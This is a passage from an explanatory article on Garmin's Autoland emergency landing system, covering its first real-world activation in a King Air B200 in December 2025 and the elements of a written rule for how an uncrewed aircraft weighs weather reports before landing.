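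These omissions would be hard to accept on an ordinary flight, and Franklin notes that Autoland is not approved for normal flights. In an emergency without a capable pilot, however, refusing to land usually means flying on until the fuel runs out, so wrongly refusing a landing can be as deadly as wrongly attempting one. Autoland can therefore reasonably accept a landing that an airline would refuse.

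### The first emergency landing

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* gives the operator's account. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically, and Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

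Both pilots were conscious and could have switched Autoland off, but they left it on because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they didn't know why the plane had lost pressure. They monitored the system, ready to take over, and the plane landed safely. The FAA said in a statement, reported in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. When SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* appeared, the agency was still investigating and the cause of the pressure loss was unknown.

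During the flight, Autoland falsely broadcast "pilot incapacitation". Its software had apparently treated the pilots' failure to cancel the system as evidence that they couldn't fly. A more accurate message would have stated only that the emergency system was in control. The error did no known harm, but false details in an emergency message can mislead the people who respond to it.

The landing was also still the only recorded real-world activation in mid-October 2026, according to Daleo (2026) in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. Garmin's roughly 800 test flights in the Piper M600 by spring 2019 are better evidence that the system can land. The operator attributes the choice of airport only to "Garmin criteria", so its account doesn't show how well the system weighed the weather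 data.

### What the written rule needs

A rule for ordinary operations needs six elements. The table gives an example for an uncrewed cargo aircraft on approach, with illustrative figures.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source ranking by phase | A report below the minimum stops the approach before the final approach fix. From decision height down, the aircraft's own sensors can stop the landing. |
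| Maximum data age | 10 minutes for visibility and 30 for QNH, or less when a reading is close to its limit |
| Disagreement threshold | A test statistic above 10.83 |
| Fallback | Hold, then divert while fuel allows. Below decision height, climb away. |
| Log | Readings and their times, software version, rule applied, action taken |
| Error reporting | A message to the airport when two aircraft find the same fault |

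The maximum age of a report should depend on how quickly the quantity can change and how close it is to the limit. If visibility can fall by 100 metres a minute and the minimum is 800 metres, a report of 1,600 metres can be used for 8 minutes, but a report of 1,000 metres can be used for only 2. After that, the system should treat the report as missing.

A disagreement above the threshold shouldn't always stop the aircraft. If both readings are well above the minimum, it can land and report the conflict. If one is below the minimum, the source ranking and fallback apply. In either case, the system should stop averaging the readings. The threshold may also need to vary with camera image quality. ASSURE demonstrated a measure of image quality that could help set extra safety margins in poor viewing conditions.

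The log should cover refusals to land as well as landings. After a diversion, the operator can compare the aircraft's readings with later weather reports and the outcomes of other aircraft's landings. The operator needs these comparisons to replace the assumed error rates with measured ones.

Error reports should go to someone who can correct the official record. Each report should state what the aircraft measured, where and when, and that person should diagnose the discrepancy. The aircraft should follow the existing rule until a correction arrives, because its report is not independent evidence that the official figure is wrong.
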